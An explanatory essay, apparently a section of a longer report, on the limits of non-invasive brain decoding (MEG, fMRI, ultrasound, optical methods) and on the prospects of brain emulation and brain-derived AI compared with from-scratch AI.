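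Experimenters can test how much of a decoder's accuracy depends on the brain recording by replacing the recording with an artificial signal and training the decoder again. In *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text*, Jayalath and Parker Jones (2026) report an independent test of this kind, done at Oxford, on the first Brain2Qwerty. The decoder identified 34.9% of characters with real MEG and 6.8% with the artificial signal, when common and rare characters are weighted equally. Random guessing would give 3.45%, so most of Brain2Qwerty's accuracy depends on the real recording.

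The test shows that the recording matters, but not that everything useful in it comes from the brain. Small head or muscle movements accompany typing and might also affect the recording. Testing people who only attempt or imagine the movements would settle this and be closer to the intended medical use.

### Decoders that work without a brain

Decoders of heard speech have done much worse in such tests. An influential one, from *Decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings across 723 participants* (2024), takes a three-second stretch of recording from the start of each word and processes all the stretches in a sentence together. People speak several words in three seconds, so the stretches overlap. If the second stretch begins 0.15 seconds after the first, it contains most of the same recording, shifted by that amount. A network can measure the shift, and a shift that small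 means the first word was short, so it is more likely to be "the" than "elephant".

Jayalath and Parker Jones measured how much this helps, using the 50 most common words in a set of recordings. The decoder identified 22.3% of words from real MEG and 22.0% from an artificial signal divided at the same moments. It scored 22.9% when given only the intervals between words. When it had to decode each segment separately and could not use the overlap, it scored 9.5% on real MEG. That is almost five times the 2% expected from guessing, so the brain signal does contain some information about the words, but it is less than half the 22.3% scored with the original method.

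Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal shortcuts confound non-invasive auditory language decoding and motivate shortcut-free evaluation*, reached the same conclusion with other models and found two more shortcuts. The number of stretches in a sentence shows how many words it has, and some networks can also detect how long the sentence lasts. In one test on new listeners, everyone had heard the same sentences, so a network could identify many of the sentences from length alone. The phoneme error (wrong speech sounds) was 24% with random noise and 36% with real brain recordings, perhaps because the recordings made it harder for the network to use the length.

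With all three shortcuts removed, brain recordings had little or no advantage over noise in two of the three datasets. The exception was LibriBrain, in which one person listened for over 50 hours. Jayalath and Parker Jones used an enlarged version of it, with about 80 hours from the same listener, which probably explains why they found a usable signal. They also told their decoder when each word began. Zhang, Li and colleagues did not, and programs that tried to detect word beginnings from the brain signal found only 61% of them.

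Once the shortcut was gone, Jayalath and Parker Jones could combine the brain signal with a language model much more effectively. They joined separate recordings of words into 100 short sentences that a hospital patient might need. For each word, the decoder had five recordings and 92 possible answers. The word error rates show what each part contributed.

| Input | Word error |
|---|---|
| Language model alone | 73.8% |
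| Brain recordings alone | 74.3% |
| Language model with noise | 97.1% |
| Language model with recordings matched to the wrong words | 88.3% |
| Language model with the correct recordings | 36.6% |

Neither source is much use alone, but together they halve the error. The language model alone is the fairest baseline, because noise pushes the model away from sensible guesses. The lower error also depends on the set-up. The error rises to 65.6% with one recording per word, and is 55.2% with five recordings but no hint that a patient is speaking.

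Decoding ordinary sentences that a person hears is much harder. *Logit Averaging During Training Sets a New State of the Art* (2026) reports that the best earlier word error rate was 88%. The survey *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026) describes an MEG decoder that had ten hours of recordings per listener and still got 65.8% of characters wrong. The second Brain2Qwerty also had ten hours per person and got 31% wrong. The tasks and programs differ, but much of the gap is probably because typing produces a separate, well-timed burst of motor cortex activity for every letter.

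### Meaning and pictures from fMRI

Functional MRI is too slow to follow single words, but it can give a rough idea of the meaning. In one example from NIH's *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words*, a participant heard "I don't have my driver's license yet" and the decoder produced "she has not even started to learn to drive yet". The meaning is close, but only "yet" matches, so correcting the output takes nine word edits for a seven-word sentence, a word error rate of 129%.

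Word error is therefore a poor measure of this decoder, and using it makes one of Meta's comparisons misleading. Meta compares its own word accuracy of 61% with 8% for other non-invasive methods. The 8% matches the result for an fMRI decoder, probably this one, that people used while listening to stories, not typing.

The fMRI decoder needed a lot of cooperation. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre pointed out that only three people took part, each listening to 16 hours of stories in the scanner, and that the output was still not always accurate. Scientific American's *AI Decodes Visual Brain Activity* describes a newer method, "mind captioning", that writes sentences about what a person is seeing or picturing.

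Reconstructed pictures look more impressive and are easier to overrate. *MindEye2* (2024) reconstructs photographs that people viewed during fMRI. Its developers trained it on scans from several people, up to 40 hours each, then adapted it to a new person with one hour of scans. Unlike the Brain2Qwerty tests, this one included a new person, but the program still needed that person's own data. The pictures were better when the program had the full set of scans.

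The program converts a scan into a compact description of the image, and an image generator then produces a picture that fits the description. If the description amounts to "a long-legged bird standing in water", the generator adds the feathers, the ripples and the light. Viewers may therefore overestimate how much detail the scan captured. Picking the right photograph out of 1,000 takes only about ten bits of information, so a scan can be good enough for that without being sharp.

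The controls for speech apply here too. Experimenters can give the program scans from other pictures and see how much the match declines. They can also test it on kinds of picture absent from its training data, because a generator that has learned the usual contents of the dataset can score well by drawing something typical.

### Ultrasound through an opening, and through bone

Decoders can extract more information when sensors record more detail. In 2021 a team at Caltech used functional ultrasound to record blood flow in monkeys at a resolution of 100 micrometres, through a small surgical window in the skull. The recordings came from the posterior parietal cortex, which helps to plan movements. A trained program could use them to predict whether a monkey would move its eyes or reach with its arm, whether the movement would be to the left or right, and roughly when it would happen.

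Caltech described the detail as "approaching electrophysiology", meaning recordings from electrodes. That is nearly fair for spatial detail, at about 26 neurons per cube, but not for timing, because blood responds slowly. Choosing between eye and arm and between left and right gives only two bits per movement, so the experiment shows that the images contain useful information but not how much.

In June 2026 a start-up released what it considers the most detailed image of blood vessels in a living human brain made with ultrasound through the skull. Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) explains that the image depends on microbubbles, tiny pockets of gas that technicians infuse into the bloodstream. Each bubble normally appears on ultrasound as a blur about a wavelength wide. If the bubbles are sparse enough that their blurs don't overlap, software can locate the centre of each one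 to within much less than a wavelength. Millions of these positions, collected over four minutes, form a map of the vessels.

The map shows where blood flows, not which parts of the brain are active. The method that makes it so sharp can't simply be applied to activity, because collecting enough bubbles takes four minutes and the blood response to a thought is over in seconds. Aleph says that its real goal is to measure blood flow without bubbles, and that this is harder because red blood cells scatter far less sound. It expects machine learning to recover a signal that today's processing discards. Aleph has released its data and software, so outsiders can check the vessel image, but the prediction about activity is still a company's forecast for its own product.

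Aleph also says that the physics allows "a million independent pixels throughout the brain, at less than a millimeter each". Suppose it succeeds. A brain of 1.2 litres divided into a million equal cubes gives

1,200,000 mm³ / 1,000,000 = 1.2 mm³

per cube, or about 31,000 neurons at the density of human cortex. Averaged over the whole brain, including the crowded cerebellum, it is 86,000. Smaller pixels would do better, but a million of them would no longer cover the brain. At half a millimetre wide, each would hold about 3,200 neurons, and all of them together would fill only a tenth of the brain.

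A million readings every second or two would still be a major advance for a wearable device, since fMRI offers similar detail only inside a large scanner. It would give decoders far more information than MEG does. By contrast, Aleph says, implants with 1,000 electrodes capture at most 0.001% of the brain, which is about right by volume. But those electrodes detect individual spikes, whereas each of Aleph's pixels would average the activity of tens of thousands of neurons.

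Constantin (2026), in *Bridge Neurotech raises $13.5M to read brains with ultrasound, no implant*, reports that Bridge Neurotech similarly wants to build a wearable functional ultrasound device and decode its images with AI. The company's founder, Will Biederman, designed the chip in Neuralink's first brain implants. Bridge Neurotech was enrolling its first human volunteers in October 2026, so it had no results to assess.

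The study is open to healthy adults and to people with an artificial plate replacing part of the skull. Some plates let ultrasound through much more easily than bone does, so comparing the two groups could show how much the skull weakens the signal. Bridge's better-known rival, Merge Labs, also plans to use ultrasound.

Long-term safety is another open question for all these companies. Someone might wear such a device for hours every day, and according to Zhang's review of functional ultrasound, researchers still have to establish the effects of prolonged exposure.

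### Looking for movement with light

Blood flow will always respond slowly to brain activity, so some researchers are looking for a faster signal. Brain tissue changes shape very slightly when its neurons fire. In 2024 a team at Johns Hopkins University measured this movement with a laser (*A New Path to Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface*, Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory).

The tissue moves by only tens of nanometres, but laser light can be used to measure movements that small. If the surface rises by 25 nanometres, reflected light travels 50 nanometres less. For a wavelength of 800 nanometres, that is a sixteenth of a cycle, which a special camera can detect by comparing the returning light with a reference beam. The team spent several years checking that the movement accompanied neural activity.

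David Blodgett, who led the project, divides the task into two steps: finding a signal, then recording it through a person's scalp and skull. The 2024 work dealt with the first step. The second may well be harder, because almost no light reaches the cortex and returns without being scattered, and the brain shifts by far more than a few tens of nanometres with every heartbeat.

The funding came from Next-Generation Nonsurgical Neurotechnology (N3), a programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency. N3 aimed to build a device that could read from and write to 16 points within 16 cubic millimetres of brain, without surgery. That is one point per cubic millimetre, or one for about every 25,700 neurons, so N3 could have met its target without isolating a single cell. The Johns Hopkins team contributed a candidate signal, which is well short of a working interface.

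In its newer, more ambitious programme, Firefox, DARPA wants to use safe beams of light from outside the head to detect the microscopic movements of neurons' membranes as they fire. It acknowledges that existing experimental systems have just one sensor channel and produce data faster than ordinary digital computers can process it. Teams would have a proposed 36 months to develop scanners that read several brain regions at once and analogue computers that process the measurements as they arrive.

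More channels and faster processing will help only if the one existing channel can pick out neural movement through bone. Researchers could test this directly in epilepsy patients who already have electrodes in their brains, by aiming the light at the tissue around one electrode and checking whether the movements they detect coincide with the spikes that electrode records.

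## Do the brain-based routes depend on reading living brains?

Under the main plan for copying a human brain, technicians would image it after death and outside the head, so the skull would not obstruct them. But a preserved brain has no activity to record, so researchers would have to infer how each neuron used to behave from the brain's wiring and some of its molecules. They disagree about whether that is possible without measurements from living brains, and about whose brains those measurements could come from.

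### The dispute over nanoscale probes

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) expected mass scanning and laboratory experiments to be enough to copy a brain without recording from it. As Eth summarises their plan, many automated machines would scan brain tissue in parallel while experimenters tested living neurons in dishes. Modellers would build equations from the results, use the equations to choose the next experiments, and repeat until the model was accurate enough.

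Eth was very doubtful that emulation would happen without nanoscale probes. He argued that neurons compute inside their cell bodies and branches, that synapses process signals as well as passing them on, and that neurons also influence one another through drifting chemicals and weak electric fields. Cells in a dish may behave differently from cells in a brain, so researchers would have to watch these processes inside living brains, across large circuits. Electron microscopes need dead tissue, MRI is too coarse, and a patch clamp (a fine glass pipette sealed onto a cell) follows only a few neurons at a time.

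Later research supports much of the biology behind this argument. Zanichelli and colleagues report that researchers have found 461 working peptide-receptor pairs in the worm, which has only 300 neurons. Some peptides act within seconds, and many of the worm's fast signals seem to depend on the packets that release peptides, but a wiring diagram shows none of this.

Eth overstated the number of glia, the brain's non-electrical support cells, when he wrote that they outnumber neurons ten to one. A 2009 study counted about 86 billion neurons in the human brain and about 85 billion other cells, not all of them glia, so the ratio is close to one to one. An emulation might therefore have to include about 85 billion glia instead of 860 billion. This only slightly weakens Eth's argument, which depends on whether glia affect signalling rather than on how many there are.

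The weaker step is from nanoscale processes to nanoscale probes. Some of the relevant detail survives death, since expansion microscopy can show which receptors a synapse contains. In living animals, biologists can also engineer neurons to make sensor proteins that glow in the presence of dopamine, serotonin or a few peptides, such as oxytocin. Each sensor is a single protein, so it is arguably already a nanoscale probe. However, a microscope has to be able to see it, and most of the brain's signalling chemicals still have no sensor.

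Eth also reasonably expected biology to produce more surprises. But a probe detects only what it is designed to detect, so it could miss an unknown signal just as a microscope could.

His argument is strongest as a case for measuring some living brains, but it doesn't show that researchers must measure the particular brain they want to copy. If all neurons of one type obey the same rules, researchers can learn those rules from animals and small human samples. But if each neuron has its own settings, and these leave no trace in preserved tissue, researchers will never recover them by studying other brains. Nobody knows how much of a human neuron's behaviour depends on settings of this kind.

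### How far recording falls short

Recording every neuron in a living human brain would make much of this inference unnecessary. Schons estimates the data rate by assuming 200 samples a second from each neuron:

86 × 10⁹ × 200 ≈ 1.7 × 10¹³

or about 17 trillion values a second. For the best optical recordings he gives a million neurons sampled about 20 times a second, which is 20 million values. That is 860,000 times too few.

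The true shortfall is probably larger. Zanichelli and colleagues write that the experiment that recorded a million neurons in mice sampled each one twice a second. That is two million values a second, 8.6 million times fewer than needed.

These recordings also need surgery and genetic engineering. In one preparation, surgeons replace the top of a mouse's skull with curved glass, which exposes roughly a million neurons and stays usable for at least 11 weeks. Few people would agree to this surgery, and it would expose only the surface of a human brain.

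Past progress gives a rough idea of how long the gap might last. In the 1980s, according to Schons, electrodes sampled about five cells 200 times a second, or 1,000 values a second. That rate took about 40 years to reach two million, doubling every 3.6 years. At that pace, another 23 doublings would take 84 years. The same calculation with 20 million instead of two million gives 55 years. Neither figure is a forecast, because the gains came from small or exposed brains and the obstacles in a human head are different.

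The target may be stricter than necessary. Most neurons fire only a few times a second, so most of the 17 trillion values would record no activity. Modellers could also fit neurons in batches. At a million neurons per one-hour session, a human brain would need 86,000 sessions, or about ten years of continuous recording. Depth is the bigger problem, because even the three-photon lasers that researchers use to stimulate deeper neurons in mice typically reach only 1 to 1.3 millimetres, about half the thickness of the human cortex.

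### Learning to infer function from structure

Zanichelli and colleagues don't expect anyone to close this gap soon. Researchers will have maps of large brains, made from dead tissue, long before they have complete recordings, and they will need a way to get from one to the other.

They plan to learn how to do this in small animals. Experimenters would record as much neural activity as they could in a worm, fish or fly, stimulate chosen neurons to see which others respond, and then map the same animal's wiring and molecules. With data from enough animals, they could train a model to predict how a neuron behaves from its structure and molecular labels. They would test the model on animals left out of the training data, then apply it to bigger brains, supplemented by whatever partial recordings exist.

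This approach combines parts of both older positions. It uses measurements from living brains, as Eth demands, but takes them from animals. As in Sandberg and Bostrom's position, nobody has to record the whole human brain. The approach is unproven. Zanichelli and colleagues call inferring function from structure an unsolved challenge, and Schons calls it speculative and "surprisingly underexplored".

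Evidence is mixed on whether wiring alone can predict how a brain works. Signals in the worm often took routes that its wiring did not predict, while the fly model by Shiu and colleagues predicted feeding well with one tuned number. A second fly model from 2024, which Zanichelli and colleagues also describe, covers about 45,000 neurons of the visual system. Its developers knew the wiring and which synapses excite or inhibit, but not the neurons' electrical properties. They used machine learning to find values for those properties that let the network judge movement in clips from an animated film. Although it was trained without neural recordings, the network reproduced known responses of real fly neurons, including their preferences for particular directions of movement.

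This result is encouraging for emulation, because knowing what the circuit does helped to supply the missing values. But the developers could train the network only because they knew that this part of the fly's brain detects motion. The method would not work for most of the human cortex, where nobody can say so precisely what a circuit does.

Knowing the wiring can also reduce the number of stimulation experiments needed. A fly's 140,000 neurons form almost 20 billion ordered pairs, far too many to test, but only about 0.01% of the pairs share a synapse, which leaves around two million. This 10,000-fold reduction assumes that neurons without a synapse between them have little direct effect on each other. The worm's peptides show that this assumption can fail, although labels for peptides and receptors might show where it fails.

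A rule may also fail to carry over from one species to another. Most worm neurons don't use spikes, and fly brains are built very differently from mammalian ones, so a rule that works on unseen flies may still fail in people. As an intermediate step, researchers could test it on the cubic millimetre of mouse cortex that the MICrONS project both recorded and mapped, and perhaps on small samples of human tissue.

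Schons thinks that studies costing tens of millions of dollars could show how much data the method needs for mammals, and what kind. The first zebrafish to have both its activity recorded and its brain scanned has cost more than $10 million since 2019, though later ones should be much cheaper. He estimates that about $100 million could pay for an industrial operation to record and map several whole insect or fish brains, and that an accurate emulation of a brain that size could arrive within three to eight years. Even then, researchers might discover that they need hundreds of molecular labels per neuron, which would make the human version far more expensive.

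Carboncopies, a non-profit that promotes brain emulation, holds that the main difficulty has shifted from collecting data to building and validating models. That view fits the progress in wiring maps but is too optimistic about the other data modellers need. Very few datasets combine activity and wiring from the same animal, and without more of them modellers have little to validate their models against.

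### Where living data can come from

Animals are the best source of cell-level data because experimenters can record and stimulate their neurons, then map the same tissue. They can also pool data from many animals. The International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of 11 laboratories, trained 115 mice to turn a wheel in response to a pattern on a screen. Its researchers inserted probes 547 times and covered 267 brain areas, though each probe sampled only a tiny part of one brain. Such pooled data describe a typical mouse rather than any particular one.

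Implanted electrodes are the main alternative for people. They bypass the skull and detect individual spikes within milliseconds. According to Schons, an array usually records up to 1,000 neurons, or one in every 86 million in a human brain. Adding electrodes means pushing more needles into the brain, and each one damages tissue. It can also be hard to tell which neuron produced which signal. Doctors implant electrodes only where a patient needs them or a trial requires them, so large parts of the healthy brain remain unsampled.

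Surgeons sometimes remove healthy-looking cortex to reach a tumour or the source of a patient's seizures. Laboratories can keep slices of it alive for a while, measure how single human neurons respond to current, and then image the same cells. These experiments can directly test whether rules learned in mice hold for people. But the slices have lost their long-range inputs and normal supply of neuromodulators, so Eth's worry about cells outside the brain fully applies.

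| Source | What it offers | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | Up to a million neurons at once, stimulation of chosen cells, and wiring from the same brain | Human abilities such as language, and any one person's memories |
| Implanted electrodes | Spikes from up to about 1,000 human neurons during normal thought | Nearly all of the brain |
| Tissue from surgery | Electrical behaviour and structure of the same human cells | Normal inputs and behaviour |
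| Non-invasive scans | The whole brain, in healthy people, for many hours | Individual neurons and their spikes |

None of these sources can replace the others. Emulation would probably benefit most from learning the rules in animals and checking them in human tissue. Non-invasive scans provide the least information about single cells, but only they can cover a healthy person's whole brain during a conversation or a film.

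### The Stanford Digital Brain Project

On 2 November 2026, Stanford's Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute launched a large project that will test how much researchers can get from such scans. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that the team wants to collect about 14,000 hours of recordings from roughly 100 people over five years (about 140 hours per person), then train an AI model on the recordings. Private donors are funding the project, and Stanford has not disclosed the amount. Nine days after the launch, Chan's *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain* (2026) reported that the team was still waiting for ethical approval to recruit participants.

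The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) plans ten sets of experiments. Its researchers will use an fMRI scanner with an unusually strong magnet to locate brain activity to within about a millimetre, and a wearable MEG helmet to time it to within about a millisecond. In the first set, people will watch and listen to natural scenes, direct their attention, make judgments from memory and describe what they experienced.

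Each person will use the two machines one after the other. A model can combine the recordings where a scene produces much the same response both times, as it often does in the visual cortex. But a stray thought in the scanner won't be repeated in the helmet, so the recordings can't capture both the location and the exact timing of the same thought.

The amount of data sounds enormous, but it is small by the standard of single neurons. Suppose the team spent all 14,000 hours on fMRI and got one value a second from each cubic millimetre of a 1.2-litre brain. The total would be

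14,000 × 3,600 × 1,200,000 ≈ 6 × 10¹³ values

Recording every neuron 200 times a second would produce that many in 3.5 seconds.

The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute hopes that a model made to match both kinds of scan, as well as behaviour, will be sharper than either scan alone and will even rival invasive recordings. It calls this the "Super-Resolution Modeling Hypothesis". A good model might well predict readings from sheets of electrodes on the brain's surface, which also average large groups of cells. Matching recordings of single neurons is much less plausible, because neither kind of scan can tell a neuron from its neighbours, and more hours of scanning would not change that.

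The model could still fill in neuron-level detail by learning from animals or implants what such activity usually looks like. The result might be statistically realistic, but it would not be a measurement of that person's neurons. Researchers could test how much of the detail is real by scanning epilepsy patients who have electrodes in their brains and comparing the model's predictions with the electrode recordings.

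The team also wants to predict how the brain responds when someone disturbs it. Daniel Yamins, a Stanford psychologist and computer scientist, told Chan that the aim is to find where to intervene to move a diseased brain to a healthy state. Such predictions need their own tests, because recordings of people watching films may not show why two areas are active together. One may drive the other, or a third may drive both. Researchers could tell which by stimulating one of the areas with magnetic pulses or focused ultrasound.

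Stanford's planned model will be an artificial neural network trained on data from many people. The press has called it a digital twin, but IFLScience's *How Close Are Scientists To Creating "Digital Twins" Of Human Brains?* (2026) uses that term for a copy of a single brain that can still learn and adapt like the original. The model might predict which areas respond to a scene, in what order, and how attention changes the response. It will not contain anyone's synapses, so it can't hold the memories stored in them, and by the definitions used in emulation research it is a simulation.

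A more modest version of the idea, a model of the mouse visual cortex by Wang and colleagues, already works. Andreas Tolias, who led the work, told Stanford Medicine (2025) that he believed digital twins of "at least parts of the human brain" would eventually be possible. But the mouse model was trained on recordings of tens of thousands of individual neurons, and the new project will have no such recordings.

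Scientists also disagree about what a successful model would teach them. In November 2026 the neuroscientists Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault debated whether a model that predicts brain activity helps to explain it, and whether an explanation has to include the body. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that Meta, Neuralink and others have released or begun building models that predict activity in human or mouse brains. As with the mouse model, researchers would still have to interpret a large network to learn any general principles from it.

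### How much the skull matters to each goal

The difficulty of reading a brain through the skull is a secondary obstacle to emulation. Researchers need living brains to learn how neurons behave, but most of these can be animal brains, and the wiring can be mapped from dead tissue. The limits of non-invasive reading matter more for checking a copy of a particular person. The natural test would be to scan that person watching a set of films, then check whether the emulation predicts those scans when given the same films. This would catch gross errors but could easily pass a copy with the wrong memories. An emulation of a generic human brain would not have to match any particular person so closely.

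Brain-derived AI depends even less on reading single human neurons. Eth thought nanoscale probes were less necessary here than for emulation, because general principles may be enough. Researchers can get cell-level data about learning, vision and movement from animals. The skull is an obstacle mainly to studying language and other abilities that animals lack, for which researchers have to rely on scans and a small number of patients. Even for those abilities, Jonas and Kording's chip experiment suggests that better recordings would not be enough without a good theory.

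The skull matters most when joining a person to an AI, because the link has to connect to the user's own living brain, and neither a mouse nor a preserved brain can replace it. Decoded typing shows that a blurred signal can carry simple messages out, but a richer exchange would need finer reading and much finer stimulation than anything now works through bone. Eth expected nanoscale probes to improve such interfaces, and implants already do better than scanners but require surgery. A healthy person has less reason than a paralysed patient to accept surgery, particularly when a screen and a keyboard are free of risk. Eth also pointed out that even with a perfect link, the human would still think at human speed.

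## Which route gets there first?

From-scratch AI is so far ahead that neither brain-based route is likely to catch up. The order of the other two is less certain, but brain-derived AI will probably come before emulation, because engineers can build it without understanding the whole brain, whereas an emulation has to copy nearly every part correctly.

### Understanding before copying

Byrnes expects researchers to understand the brain's learning rules well enough to build AI from them before they can emulate a brain. He argues that they can't get an emulation to work without knowing what its parts are for, and that once they know this, someone will use the knowledge to build AI, which takes less work than finishing the emulation.

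Randal Koene, who coined the term "whole-brain emulation" and co-founded Carboncopies, supports the first half of this argument. He used to stress that builders needed only a good scan and knowledge of the brain's underlying mechanisms. In a later podcast interview he called that view a bit naive, because it assumes that builders collect the right data, convert it correctly into parameters and choose the right model. They have to test each assumption, and to test a model of one person's hippocampus, for example, they must already know fairly well how human hippocampi work. Koene was talking about what emulation requires, and the conclusion that AI would come first is Byrnes's.

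Byrnes (2023), in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, describes two programs that might run a copied brain. The first is a vast list of neurons with their measured properties and connections, and nobody knows what any of it does. The second looks like ordinary machine-learning software, with named parts such as a "value function", and the scan supplies the numbers that one person's brain has learned. Byrnes thinks only the second is achievable. But anyone who had it could also run the learning algorithm without the scan, or with ten times as many artificial neurons, and would then have brain-derived AI. He thinks a period with emulations but no brain-derived AI would last a couple of years at most, because research is hard to keep secret.

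### Three of Byrnes's examples

The first example concerns breastfeeding. While a baby mammal suckles, certain neurons in the mother's hypothalamus fire together every few minutes and release a pulse of oxytocin, the hormone that makes milk flow. No synapses or direct electrical junctions link these neurons, so physiologists took about twenty years to find out what synchronised them. In a 2008 computer model, the cells release oxytocin and other chemicals from their dendrites, the branches that normally receive signals, and these drift to neighbouring cells.

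A programmer could easily imitate the rhythm that moves a crab's stomach. Physiologists took decades to derive it from the properties of the cells that produce it, even though those cells were unusually easy to study and everyone knew what the model had to reproduce. Emulating a brain without understanding it would be harder still, because modellers would often not know what behaviour the model should reproduce.

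The second example is the aversion that people and animals develop to a food if they feel sick hours after eating it. Within 15 to 30 minutes, a new taste starts two chemical changes in part of the cortex. One fades after about three hours and the other after eight, so a neuron's response to nausea can depend on a meal eaten that morning. An experimenter who recorded only the previous few seconds of input would see the same neuron respond differently to the same signal and could not explain why. Each experiment in the proposal to learn the plasticity rules from neurons in dishes might therefore have to cover hours of earlier stimulation.

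Byrnes's third example is a junction in the thalamus that joins three neurons instead of two, with a dendrite acting as an output. Copying looks easier than understanding if the brain combines a few standard components into a great many circuits. But Byrnes suspects there are about as many odd components as circuits, so measuring all the components would save no work. He argues that there are at most a few thousand distinct circuits to understand, because only about 20,000 protein-coding genes specify the whole body, including the brain. But those genes also specify the components, so the limit applies equally to both approaches.

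The examples support the claim that emulation needs far more than a wiring diagram and a standard neuron model, but they are weaker evidence about which route will succeed first. Two of the three come from evolutionarily old functions, and the hypothalamus may have many special mechanisms that the cortex lacks. A digital person also wouldn't need to produce milk. Byrnes accepts this and treats the cases as samples of a larger problem. He suggests, for example, that thinking about a concept three hours ago may make it easier to use now, which would matter for a copy expected to do research.

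### The case for copying first

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson argued that researchers can copy a brain in detail without understanding how the whole works. The brain evolved to process signals reliably, so the physical quantities that carry signals should be largely isolated from everything else in a cell. If researchers learn how each kind of cell turns inputs into outputs, they can build a working brain by connecting enough model cells. Hanson pointed to artificial ears and eyes, which already replace some of the body's signal processing.

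Implants of this kind are weaker evidence than they seem, because they send signals to a living brain that can learn to interpret an imperfect signal. An emulation has no living brain to make up for its errors. The oxytocin neurons also show that signals are not always well isolated. In the passage Byrnes quotes, Hanson expects this understanding of cells "within a millennium at the most", so the passage is much better evidence that copying is possible than that it will happen soon.

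David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, has proposed a much faster schedule. He said his plan, discussed in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, might lead to human emulations before 2040 with unlimited funding. Dalrymple had himself worked on the field's best-known failure, the attempt to emulate the worm.

A commenter on Byrnes's examples suggested a way to avoid most of the neuroscience. Researchers would film a mouse in a laboratory full of sensors and train an artificial network to make a virtual mouse behave the same way. A second network would then learn to predict the first network's parameters from a scan of the mouse's brain. If this worked, people could copy behaviour without understanding either the brain or the network. But the result would be a simulation, and its makers would still have to show that it had captured memories that didn't affect the mouse's behaviour on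 film.

A small animal could provide a fairly direct test. Modellers would build a model of a fly or fish from its wiring, its molecules and measurements of single cells, without adjusting the model to match behaviour. They would then check whether the model predicts new behaviour, including what the animal learns over several hours. Success would favour Hanson's view, particularly if nobody could explain how the model did it. Byrnes's view would gain support if modellers kept having to work out a circuit's purpose before they could find what the model was missing.

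The existing fly models give some support to each side. Shiu and colleagues predicted feeding with very simple model neurons, but building the fly vision model relied on knowing that the circuit detects motion.

Even if Hanson is right about copying, brain-derived AI has an advantage over emulation in any race. Its builders can fill gaps with ordinary software and don't need to reproduce anyone's memories. They can also start before anyone has scanned a human brain, and Byrnes regards scanning as the slow and expensive part of emulation.

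### Would emulation research produce brain-derived AI?

Bostrom warns of technology coupling, in which attempts at emulation lead to brain-derived AI first. Whether this happens depends on which part of the work succeeds. A wiring diagram mostly records what one brain has learned and reveals much less about how it learned. Research on plasticity is a more likely source of new AI, because the plasticity rules are the brain's learning algorithm. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that mapping connections without trying to reverse-engineer learning might be an exception to its argument.

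Neuroscience has contributed little to recent AI, so the effect may be small. An appendix to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that neuroscience accounts for about 3% of AI progress. A $100 million emulation project would add about 7% to one year's spending on the relevant neuroscience. It would therefore bring advanced AI forward by

0.03 × 0.07 × 365 ≈ 0.8 days

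The 3% is a guess, and the memo gives zero as the single most likely value. The appendix also includes a case in which neuroscience has a 20% chance per decade of supplying a missing idea that saves AI developers five years. In that case, the 3% becomes 10% and the result rises to about two and a half days.

Both figures are for an average early investment. Coupling should be much stronger near the end of a successful project, when researchers know the learning rules but haven't finished copying the brain. No project has reached that stage, so Bostrom's prediction remains untested.

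### Past forecasts

*Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* gives Anders Sandberg's median date for emulation technology as 2064, meaning he thought it equally likely to arrive before or after that year. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is a common name for AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. It is too early to judge Sandberg's forecast, but it falls between Schons's optimistic date in the late 2040s and his pessimistic one in the late 2090s, and it is far more cautious than Markram's failed promise of a human brain model within ten years. In 2023 Sandberg gave a talk on emulation and AI, with a title that listed three possibilities for the pair: a "Match Made in Heaven", a race between tortoise and hare, or "Too Little, Too Late" (Foresight Institute, *2023 WBE Workshop Report*, 2023).

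Hanson expected emulations to arrive before other human-level AI, probably within about a century. One of his reasons was an informal survey of AI researchers, who typically thought their own fields had come 5 to 10% of the way to human ability in the previous twenty years. At that rate, reaching human ability would take 200 to 400 years, assuming steady progress. Within a decade of his book, advances in language models had made that assumption untenable, and nobody had yet mapped even a mouse brain.

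Ray Kurzweil was closer on timing but wrong about the method. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted that a computer would pass for human in conversation by 2029, and he expected the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain. Computers learned to converse from text instead. His forecast depended heavily on cheaper computing, which could help from-scratch AI as much as brain research.

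In a 2023 reply to comments on his examples, Byrnes wrote that he did not expect language models to scale to AGI, by which he meant AI that can do groundbreaking science and invent new devices. His argument about brain-derived AI and emulation doesn't depend on this forecast, but if it is wrong, there may not be time for either to come first.

### What from-scratch AI could do by December 2026

By December 2026, from-scratch AI could do groundbreaking research in at least one field, solving major open problems in mathematics. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, as The Decoder reported. Six OpenAI papers dated 4 December contain a disproof, also by an internal model, of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, one of the main open problems in topology.

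AI also does a growing share of the work of improving AI. Over 11 weeks, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed internal data and interviewed about 15 employees at Anthropic, which makes Claude. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI (summarised in Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). By these estimates, the models would have improved about 1.2 times as fast as before without that help.

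There is good evidence of a speed-up, but its exact size is uncertain. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Readers also can't check much of the reasoning because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR's researchers found most informative.

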